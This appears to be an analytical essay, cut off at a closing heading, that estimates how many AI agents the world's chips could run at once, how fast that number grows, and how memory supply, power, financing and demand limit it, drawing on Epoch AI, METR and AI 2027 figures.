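The conversion from tokens to work is the weakest part of the estimate. The METR tasks all involve software, and Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating it. The choice of human activity matters just as much. Measuring people by their typing speed, perhaps 50 words a minute, would give 32,000 tokens per person per day and nearly 600 million workers from the same data. Epoch AI reasonably rejected spoken or written words as a measure because people think much more than they say or write, but its figure of 380 words a minute is hardly a measure of work either.

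The result also reflects how much people used the models in 2025, when much of the traffic came from chat. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) points out that chat tools spend most of their time waiting for a person's next instruction. Spread evenly over the day, 19 trillion tokens is 220 million per second, or about 6 million sessions writing continuously at 35 tokens per second. That is close to 7 million only by coincidence, since the 7 million figure counts working days rather than sessions.

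Anyone who repeats the calculation with newer data has to be careful about how they count input tokens. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already processed. A typical agent in the AgentX recordings takes in about 142,000 tokens every 12 seconds. Counting all of them as work would imply that the agent does a human working day's work every 20 seconds.

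### Dividing up the memory supply

agents = (memory shipped ÷ memory per chip) × agents per chip

The figures of 30 to 170 million and almost 2 billion agents are based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, not on comparisons with human brains or words. AI chips need this memory, so its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye describe the calculation, which converts projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 into a number of GB300-equivalents and multiplies that by the number of agents one GB300 can serve.

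The published results are enough to work backwards to the inputs. If the figure of 1.9 billion rests on the 57.5 agents per GB300 that NVIDIA reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the number of chips is

1.9 billion ÷ 57.5 = 33 million GB300-equivalents,

with about 9 billion gigabytes of fast memory between them. The most capable models then get only 1 to 5 agents per chip. Stewart gives 30 to 60 million agents for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is 1 or 2 per chip.

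Developers of closed models like Fable don't publish how many sessions they run on a chip, so outsiders have to infer it. The AgentX results for open models give some support to the range. A GB300 served 3 sessions of Kimi K3, a very large model, and at that rate 33 million chips would run about 100 million agents. The results also suggest that 1.9 billion is high for demanding work. With AgentX's longer contexts and higher speed, each chip served 21 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of 57.5, which would lower the total to about 700 million.

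Li's range before rounding appears to be 33 to 171 million agents. An agent that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees, so these agents would work the hours of about 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The United States has around 100 million knowledge workers.

Only some of the chips will run agents for customers. Developers also use chips to train models and run experiments, and companies like Google and Meta use many of theirs to recommend videos and posts. Epoch AI concluded that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. To estimate the agents' revenue, Li and Bye assume that 20 percent of the computing power serves paying customers.

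| Model | Concurrent agents, all chips | Full-time equivalents, all chips | Concurrent agents, 20% of chips | Full-time equivalents, 20% of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable, low estimate | 33 million | 140 million | 7 million | 28 million |
| Most capable, high estimate | 171 million | 720 million | 34 million | 144 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion | 380 million | 1.6 billion |

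Li and Bye call 20 percent conservative, and it is near the middle of other estimates for a leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 44 percent of its chips to run models in 2025. Dean put the share that serves customers at about 30 percent for 2025 and expected it to fall to 13 percent by the end of 2027, as the company kept more of its computing power for its own research. Some of the remaining chips would also run agents, but those agents would work for the developer.

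Even the 20 percent case assumes that every chip is installed and running. Li and Bye warn that construction and other delays could postpone when the hardware comes into use. The numbers in the table are based on the chips that memory supply allows through 2027, but the agents might not be running until later.

### The forecast in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Its supplement, Dean's *Compute Forecast*, estimates the hardware this would take. It projects that by December 2027 the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips, and the leading company will have about 15 million of those. In this forecast, the company uses 6 percent of its share, about 1 million H100-equivalents, to run AI researchers. Dean expected this to be enough to run about 1 million copies at 50 times the speed of human thought.

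The calculation resembles the one for a rack of Kimi K2.6, but with imagined hardware. Dean assumed that the company would design its own chip for running models, with 17.8 terabytes of fast memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes at half a byte per weight. After a reserve for other uses, 11 terabytes remain for KV caches, which Dean takes to be enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. Every step then moves 16 terabytes of data, so

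720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second for each of 440 copies.

A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies at that speed. At the other extreme, Dean spread each model over ten chips and ran only ten copies on each group of chips. The same thousand chips then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but total output falls by a factor of 15. Dean expected the company to choose a setup between these extremes, because research needs both many copies and fast ones.

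The cache in Dean's forecast is much larger than those of current models. Eleven terabytes shared by 440 copies is 25 gigabytes per copy, or 1.25 megabytes per token, while Kimi K2.6 uses 35 kilobytes per token. By this measure, the forecast underestimated how many copies fit in memory.

Dean's forecast may be too optimistic because it leaves out the limit on how much arithmetic the chips can do. The summary gives 1 million copies at 500 words per second, or 667 million tokens per second in total. The detailed table for the last quarter of 2027 gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, or 258 million in total. Dean expected the model to have shrunk to 2 trillion weights by then, so each token would take about 4 trillion operations. A million H100s can in theory do 2 × 10^21 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Running the table's copies would take about half of that. Running the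 summary's would take a third more than all of it, which would require numbers with fewer bits or a model that uses fewer of its weights for each token.

If the company ran its copies at 35 tokens per second and total output stayed the same, the two versions would correspond to 7 million and 19 million agents on about one percent of the world's chips. All the world's chips could then run 0.7 to 1.9 billion agents, the same range as the estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro. So *AI 2027* has a small number of copies mainly because they run very fast on little hardware. The match with DeepSeek is partly luck, though, since DeepSeek V4 Pro uses one-fortieth as many weights per token as Dean's model.

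### Why the answers are so far apart

The estimates differ partly because they count different owners' chips. OpenAI was using 480,000 H100-equivalents to run models in 2025. Li's 33 million chips come to 83 million H100-equivalents, about 170 times as many, if a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, the ratio Dean gives for an earlier chip of the same generation. Hardware forecasts agree fairly well. Dean projected in April 2025 that manufacturers would produce 96 million H100-equivalents from 2025 through 2027, which is within a fifth of the number implied by Li's report a year and a half later.

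Giving every method the same hardware removes this difference. The table applies each of them to OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents.

| Method | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, 10^15 operations per second | 116,000 | brains running without a break |
| Most capable models, 1 to 5 agents per GB300 | 0.2–1 million | concurrent agents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200 chips | 0.7 million | concurrent agents |
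| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 chips | 11 million | concurrent agents |
| Tokens, converted with METR's tasks | 2.4–24 million | people working eight hours a day |
| Llama 3 70B at devrandom's speeds | 24 million | copies at 40 tokens per second |
| Tokens, converted with the speed of thought | 79 million | people working eight hours a day |

The estimates still differ by a factor of almost 700. Converting them all to the same working hours would narrow the gap to a factor of about 200, because the highest estimate counts brains that run around the clock.

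The two rows for DeepSeek V4 Pro have the same arithmetic capacity, yet the newer chips serve 16 times as many agents. Much of the difference comes from memory, bandwidth, the connections between chips and software tuning. H100-equivalents are therefore a poor guide to the number of agents. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents had grown nearly twice as much as their arithmetic capacity.

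Most of the remaining spread in the estimates comes from the amount of computing assumed to go into a day of human work, which is by far the most uncertain input. A brain running at 10^15 operations per second would perform 2.9 × 10^19 operations in an eight-hour day. For GPT-5, the lowest estimate is 2.4 × 10^16 operations, from 240,000 tokens at 100 billion operations per token. The highest is 4.8 × 10^18, from 8 million tokens at 600 billion operations per token. The highest GPT-5 estimate is 200 times the lowest, and the brain estimate is 1,200 times the lowest.

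The number of agents that can run at once doesn't depend on how many tokens a task takes, so it doesn't measure how much each agent gets done. If a new model needs ten times as many tokens per task but writes at the same speed, the chips can still run 33 to 171 million agents, but each finishes a tenth as many tasks. Switching to a model that needs less compute multiplies the number of agents by 11 to 58 in Li's estimates, but the extra agents count as a gain only on tasks that this model can do about as well.

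The amount of computing an agent needs also depends on its work, so the same chips can run many more translation agents than software engineering agents.

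## How fast is that number growing?

In the year to mid-2026, the number of agents the world's AI chips could run grew about 4.6-fold, if the model and its work stayed the same. At that pace, the number doubles every five and a half months. It grows faster if agents can switch to smaller models that are just as capable. If every agent has to run on the best model available, it grows far more slowly, or perhaps not at all.

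Four quantities determine the number:

concurrent agents = chips × throughput per chip × share used for agents ÷ throughput per agent

Throughput is measured in tokens per second. Suppose a million chips produce 5,600 tokens per second each, a fifth of that capacity goes to agents, and each agent needs 35 tokens per second. The chips can then run

1,000,000 × 5,600 × 0.2 ÷ 35 = 32 million agents.

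Growth rates combine in the same way. If the number of chips doubles in a year, each chip produces 1.5 times as many tokens per second, and each agent needs twice as many tokens per second, the number of agents grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 1.5. A larger model or a longer context reduces the number of tokens each chip produces.

### Chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The doubling time follows from the growth rate:

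12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 = 9.1 months.

Growth was about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 57,000 H100-type chips in the first quarter of 2023 and 551,000 a year later. There are some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, November 11, 2026) note that they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

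The total stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth should settle near the same rate, because recent sales make up most of the stock.

### From chips to agents

Arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Combining the index with sales data gives a total for the world's stock of chips, with each type weighted by how well it runs models.

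By this measure, Li found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic therefore served 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier (4.6 ÷ 2.6), largely because newer chips made up more of the stock. Nvidia sold about 200,000 new B200 chips in the last quarter of 2024. A year later there were 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, which Epoch AI estimates made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI arithmetic capacity.

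Li expects growth to slow from this pace, which could happen as new chips finish replacing old ones. Suppose new chips serve four times as many agents per unit of arithmetic as old ones, and their share of the stock rises from 20 to 60 percent in a year. The average number of agents per unit of arithmetic then rises from 1.6 to 2.8 times the old chips' level, or by a factor of 1.75. If the share went on to reach 100 percent, the average would rise from 2.8 to 4, a factor of only 1.4, and then stay there until another generation arrived. Some new chips also improve only some specifications. A GB300 rack, for example, has 50 percent more peak arithmetic than a GB200 rack but the same memory bandwidth.

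In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a slower long-run growth rate of 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and context length. It found that arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and reasoned that the slower of the two would eventually limit growth. Epoch AI also reports that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million terabytes per second from memory.

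| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Total computing power, year to mid-2026 | 2.6× | 9 months |
| Capacity to run a fixed model, Epoch AI's trend | 3.4× | 7 months |
| Capacity to run agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6× | 5.5 months |

The 3.4-fold trend may already be a little optimistic. With the stock growing 2.5-fold a year, sustaining that trend would require each unit of arithmetic to serve 36 percent more agents every year.

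### The share that goes to agents

Long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of commercial AI services, according to Quilici and colleagues. On the OpenRouter service, agents' token use grew 14-fold in the six months to August 2026 while human use grew 2.8-fold, raising agents' share of the traffic from about half to 84 percent. The figures overstate how much chip time agents take, since most of their tokens come from the cache, but they show how quickly the share can rise. Growth from a rising share is also limited. If agents already had 84 percent of the chip time used to run models, taking the rest would add less than a fifth to their number.

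Training competes for the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as chip sales have grown since 2024. If both trends continued, training would take up a growing share of the world's chips.

A single company's share can also change. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The number of copies of its own models that Anthropic can run may therefore grow faster than the world total.

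### The falling price of a given ability

So far the model has stayed the same, but an operator who only needs a certain level of ability can switch to a cheaper model whenever one becomes good enough. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured how quickly this makes AI cheaper. The study uses five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For a given score on one of them, it finds the cheapest way to reach that score at different dates over the past three years. On average the price falls 47 percent a quarter. After four quarters

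0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 = 0.079

of it is left, so the same score costs about a thirteenth as much.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop in cost, or roughly 80-fold a year.

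The price in the example fell much faster than the average because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that they fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. The decline also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

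Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a fall of only about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and none in the last six months of that period.

Zhu's number is so much smaller mainly because it covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas Roodman follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and estimated how the price of a token varies with a model's capability. An operator who wants as many agents as possible would choose the cheapest adequate model, so Roodman's method fits the question better.

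Zhu's work points to a weakness in all estimates based on benchmarks. Six of the nine benchmarks that one of Zhu's tests could check showed signs that newer models had trained on the questions or similar material. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it substantially reduced the estimated fall in price under two of the three methods Zhu tried. A cheap new model may match an older one on benchmarks and still be worse at real work, in which case the price of useful ability has fallen less than 13-fold a year.

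### Why the two growth rates can't be multiplied

It is tempting to multiply the 4.6-fold growth in capacity by the 13-fold fall in price and conclude that the number of equally capable agents grows 60-fold a year. This counts better hardware twice. The price of a task is roughly

cost of a chip-second × markup × tokens per task ÷ tokens per chip-second.

The last term, throughput per chip, is also in the formula for the number of agents. If a new chip costs the same as an old one but produces twice as many tokens, the price of a task halves and each chip runs twice as many agents. Both changes come from the same doubling in throughput, so multiplying them to get a fourfold gain would count it twice.

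Prices also fall for reasons that don't affect how many agents can run at once. If a company halves its markup or sells at a loss to attract customers, the price drops, but its chips can't run any more copies. If a model learns to solve a problem with half as many tokens, the price of solving it halves, but the number of agents running at once stays the same.

*The Price of Progress* attributes the fall in price to economic forces, more efficient hardware and more efficient algorithms. Gains from algorithms add to the number of agents, on top of hardware growth, only when they let the same hardware produce more tokens of a given quality, for example by getting the same ability from fewer weights or a smaller KV cache. None of these price studies measures those gains separately for agents. A threefold gain per year seems a reasonable assumption, since it is below the 5- to 10-fold total that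 includes hardware and competition.

### Copies of the best model

Developers use much of the gain to build more demanding models. If the computing for a training run grows fivefold a year, and the developer increases the number of weights and the amount of training text by the same factor, each grows by

√5 = 2.2 times a year.

A token from the newest model then takes 2.2 times as much arithmetic as a token from the previous year's model. This is a rough estimate, because arithmetic per token can grow more slowly than the number of weights in a mixture-of-experts model, and developers can use the extra computing to train for longer instead of building a larger model.

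Prices suggest something similar. Zhu observes that new models tend to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass, and the average posted price of the benchmarked models on sale rose by about 7 percent a year. More efficient chips should have made tokens cheaper, so newer models are probably using up much of the saving, although higher markups could also have kept prices up.

Contexts are getting longer too. NVIDIA, citing OpenRouter's data on 100 trillion tokens of use, reports that the average prompt has grown about fourfold and that a request from an agent uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. When reading the KV cache is the main limit, an agent with twice the context uses nearly twice the capacity. Long reasoning has the same effect while it stays in the context.

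By Stewart's totals for the world's chips, an operator can run more than ten times as many copies of a cheaper model as of the best one at any given time. A given budget also pays for more agents on a cheaper model. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day, which pays for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. An agent that writes 35 tokens per second without a break produces 3 million tokens a day, so the budget covers one or two agents on Claude or about eight on Kimi.

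Shortages could widen the gap. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens Google and other providers process was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens with a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. Epoch AI expects that if demand keeps outgrowing supply, the best models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones. The comparison is uncertain because the token counts include cached input and the sizes of the models that processed them are unknown.

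### Do longer tasks cost more per hour of work?

METR, whose software tasks Epoch AI used to count digital workers, rates models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. The philosopher Toby Ord has asked whether the cost of running agents rises as they complete longer tasks. If a new model can do tasks ten times as long but needs a hundred times as much computing for each, an hour's worth of human work becomes ten times as expensive.

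There is a mechanical reason to expect some increase. An agent takes in its whole context again at every turn, so its total input grows faster than the number of turns. If it adds 1,000 tokens per turn, 100 turns come to

1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 = 5.05 million tokens,

and 200 turns come to 20.1 million. Doubling the length of the session quadruples the input. Most of this text is in the cache and therefore cheap, and agents can summarise their history to shorten it, so the actual increase is smaller. Failures add to the cost as well. If only half the attempts at a long task succeed, each success costs as much as two attempts.

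The newer price data only partly answer Ord's question. Roodman's study shows that the price of a given task falls, even when the model needs a lot of reasoning. But the study uses exam questions and games, which are mostly much shorter than the projects people hope to give agents. It also holds difficulty fixed, while Ord asks about tasks that keep getting longer. Zhu looked for a fall in the price per completed task and couldn't establish one. This is only weak evidence that costs are rising, because Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and applied it to all earlier months.

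The price of a given task can fall while the price of the longest task agents can do rises. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. For $1,000, GPT-5.6 Luna could answer 2.5 million GPQA questions. Tasks that agents could not do a year ago had no price then, so a falling price index leaves out much of what people now spend on agents.

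### Two years ahead

The table projects the number of agents in two years as a multiple of today's number. It assumes that the share of chips used for agents and the speed of each agent stay the same, and each column uses a different yearly growth rate for the capacity to run a fixed model. The figures for equal ability also include the assumed threefold yearly gain from better models. The figures for the best model assume that computing per token grows 2.2-fold a year, and the last row also assumes that contexts grow 1.5-fold a year, which reduces the number of agents in proportion.

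| Agents run on | 2.6× a year | 3.4× a year | 4.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model as today | 7 | 12 | 21 |
| The cheapest model with the same ability | 61 | 104 | 190 |
| The best model at the time | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| The best model at the time, with longer contexts | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The middle column is probably the best guide, because 4.6-fold growth depends on a change of chip generation and 2.6-fold growth leaves out improvements in memory and communication. If so, a company that can run 100,000 copies of its best model today could in two years run about 10 million agents as capable as today's best, but only 100,000 to 230,000 copies of its new best model.

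The results for equal ability depend heavily on the threefold gain. With a twofold gain, the middle column drops from 104 to 46. The results for the best model could be too low because the table leaves out improvements in serving software, which would let the same chips run more copies of any model. All the rows assume that manufacturers can keep increasing the supply of chips and that operators can find the power and money to run them.

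## What could keep the number down?

The supply of high-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on the number of agents today, and the largest suppliers expect it to stay tight for years. The next limit is the number of sites with enough electricity. Lenders have so far supplied the money, but they will continue only if customers pay for the agents' work. Companies also need chips to train models, test ideas and answer chat messages, so some of the chips already running may not be available for agents.

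### Memory and packaging

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced logic dies and joins them to the memory in a step called advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

Epoch AI found in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory has limited it since. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Makers of phones and PCs use many of the other dies, so AI companies can get more by outbidding them. Nobody else uses much HBM or advanced packaging, so more of either requires new production lines.

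TSMC has been adding packaging lines, and TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* projects that the shortfall will narrow from about 20 percent early in 2026 to about 10 percent by the end of the year. Memory supply is further behind. SK Hynix warned in October 2026 that the shortage could last through 2030, and long-term contracts already cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Customers want more than twice as much HBM as the company can ship (Nexithon Technologies, *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029*, 2026), and its chief executive expects the shortage to be worst in 2027 (Roach, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, 2026).

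Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines in them, which suggests that the memory shortage is real. Still, memory makers benefit when customers fear a shortage, because worried customers sign longer contracts.

Manufacturers can increase the supply of usable memory a little by accepting slower memory. Nexithon Technologies reports that Nvidia lowered the memory bandwidth of its coming Vera Rubin chips by 13 percent so that more of the available memory would qualify. Where bandwidth is the limit, each chip then runs up to 13 percent fewer agents, and Nvidia would have to build up to 15 percent more chips to support the same number.

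Logic chips may be the next component to run short after memory. Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Epoch AI expects AI chips to take a growing share of the most advanced chip production.

### Data centres and power

Li's projection for 2025 through 2027 works out at 33 million GB300-equivalents. At 0.94 kilowatts each, the chips and their memory alone would draw

33 million × 0.94 kW = 31 gigawatts.

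OpenAI's entire computing fleet had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Processors, networking and cooling would add to the 31 gigawatts.

Newer chips do more computation per gigawatt. OpenAI's electrical capacity grew about tenfold in two years, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its computing power grew about 17-fold. A limit on electricity would therefore slow the growth in the number of agents without stopping it.

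Land is easy to find, but a site also needs a large grid connection, permits, electrical equipment and a builder who is ready to start. Few companies have all of these, so Anthropic is spreading one project over five sites from several developers. The five sites total 1,430 megawatts, and the largest has 430. Ruppel (2026), in *Digital Power Digest*, an industry newsletter, lists strain on the grid, local opposition and new rules in Pennsylvania among the constraints already in effect.

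Delays matter because capacity grows so quickly. If the number of agents would otherwise grow 3.4-fold a year, holding back all new hardware for six months leaves

1 ÷ √3.4 = 54 percent

of the number expected at any given date. The growth rate afterwards is the same, so the world reaches each level half a year late. The delay also doesn't simply add to the memory shortage. Every chip needs both memory and a powered site, so at any moment only the scarcer of the two limits the number of working chips.

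### Money

In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since provided for the project.

The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company created for this one deal borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the machines if the payments stop. Anthropic therefore needs enough income to cover the lease payments, rather than $34.5 billion of its own.

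Broadcom, which profits when companies install more TPUs, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest part of that sum but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing. On $24 billion, the difference would cost $660 million a year. That figure somewhat overstates the value of the backing, because the lenders without it are also the last to be repaid.

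The buildings are financed in a similar way. Lenders provided about $15.2 billion for the five sites. Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies them to Anthropic, and if it stops paying, Google covers part of the lenders' losses.

Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading companies' computing power. The Anthropic deals support this for projects of tens of billions of dollars, since most of the lending came before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Forkast reports that a second package of $36 billion was in preliminary talks in August 2026. But Broadcom and the lenders want to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. The first deals involved about $45 billion of debt per gigawatt, including the buildings, so 20 gigawatts would take about $900 billion. If suppliers backed the same share as before, Broadcom or companies like it would have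 to back about $600 billion for the chips alone, and the Anthropic deals don't show that they could.

Getting chips in a hurry is expensive, as Anthropic's accounts show. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It had spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Revenue rose more slowly, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, so the company took in about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computing, down from a little over $2. About half of the third quarter's computing, $5.0 billion, was under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, according to the company filing quoted by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The extra cost and a $2.0 billion charge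 for matching donations helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

To replace the expensive short-term capacity, Anthropic has signed contracts worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, though the payments are spread over up to two decades. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The share sale described in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) would add roughly $56 to $63 billion before fees. Most of the rest has to come from customers, who can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

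### Who gets the chips

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. The DeepMind estimate could be off by more than half. The five labs' total was 6.1 million, or about 30 percent of the world's stock if that stock was around 21 million.

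These companies can grow faster than the world total by taking chips from other uses, but only for a while. Raising their share of the total from 30 to 100 percent would multiply their computing power by a little over three, about as much as it has recently grown each year. As Epoch AI argues, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production as their share rises. They also have to compete with their own suppliers. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and its filing warns that these suppliers could put their own needs first.

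An AI company uses the same chips to train its next model, run experiments on how to train it, answer chat messages and run agents. The best figures are for OpenAI, which in 2025 used about half its computing power to run models for customers and half for research and development. In 2024, research and development had the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. These figures don't separate agents from chat.

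A simple model shows why a company might split its computing power fairly evenly. Suppose the value of what its models produce is

value = R × Dᵃ,

where R is the computing power that runs models, D is the computing power for research and development, and the exponent a measures how much development improves the models. With R + D fixed, value is highest when

D ÷ (R + D) = a ÷ (1 + a).

If doubling development compute doubles the value of each running copy, then a = 1 and the best split is half for development and half for running copies. If it adds only 41 percent, then a = 0.5 and development should get a third. A company earns nothing from its models if it has no chips to run them on, but it will probably lose customers to competitors if it stops improving them.

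The model leaves out the delay between development and its benefits, which come months later. A company that expects many more customers next year therefore has reason to spend more on development now. This may be why OpenAI devoted a larger share to development in 2024, though it may simply have had fewer customers then. Its even split in 2025 fits a = 1 but doesn't prove that the company was weighing costs and benefits this way.

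A company that now uses half its chips to run models can at most double its agents by stopping all research and training. At 3.4-fold growth a year, new hardware also doubles the number of agents in seven months.

### Shortage or glut?

In May 2026, Epoch AI predicted a shortage and higher prices for the largest models, because token use was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to serve it was growing only 3.4-fold. If both trends continue, the ratio of demand to capacity will grow about 2.9-fold each year.

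When demand overtakes supply depends on how far apart they start. All providers together were processing about 5 billion tokens per second. If eight of every nine were input, that is

5 billion ÷ 9 = 560 million output tokens per second.

Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 and requests of that shape, or 36 times as many. At the growth rates above, demand would catch up in a little over three years. But much of that margin isn't available, because companies use many of the chips for other work and some leading models are larger than Kimi.

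Compute for coding agents could run short much sooner. Epoch AI estimated that if the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily all used it as much as staff at Meta or some engineers at Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of context, the same chips could produce 500 million per second, or about 1.7 billion if most of the input is already cached. Anthropic was already reducing quotas at peak hours and encouraging use at other times.

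Five months later, Li and Bye warned of a possible glut of computing power. They assume that 20 percent of 2027's computing power will serve customers, which would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

The range seems to correspond to the 30 to 60 million agents that Stewart gives for Claude Fable 5, since both double from bottom to top. A fifth of those is 6 to 12 million agents, so each would have to earn

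$2.6 trillion ÷ 6 million = about $430,000 a year,

or $50 for every hour it runs. For the hours of one full-time employee, the customer would pay about $100,000 a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 20 percent of computing power serves customers. If only a tenth did, the revenue needed would halve to between $1.3 and $2.7 trillion, not far above the trend. If half did, the revenue needed would be $6.5 to $13 trillion.

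The two forecasts disagree mostly about how much customers will pay for each token. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $105 billion a year by August 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). To reach Li and Bye's range of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion by the end of 2027, that revenue would have to grow 11- to 19-fold a year. Epoch AI forecasts that token use will grow tenfold a year. If prices stayed the same, revenue would grow at the same rate and reach about $2.3 trillion, close to the bottom of Li and Bye's range. But a shift to cheaper models and a growing share of cached input would both lower the average price per token. If that price halved every year, revenue would grow fivefold a year while token use grew tenfold.

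Both can also be right about different times and products. The best models can be scarce in 2026 even if, by the end of 2027, there are more chips than customers will pay for at today's prices. Prices would then probably fall. If they fell from $50 an hour to between $10 and $19, customers spending $1 trillion a year could employ all 6 to 12 million agents. Chip owners would have good reason to accept the lower price, since running an installed chip costs little compared with buying another.

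A glut would therefore reduce the owners' income long before it reduced the number of agents. The effect on the number of agents would come later, when companies with debts to repay ordered fewer chips. Memory makers face the same risk. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) raises the possibility of overcapacity after the present shortage. SK Hynix's shares lost about half their value between the middle of the year and late October, as investors worried about slow data-centre construction and poor returns on AI spending.

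### Prices since May

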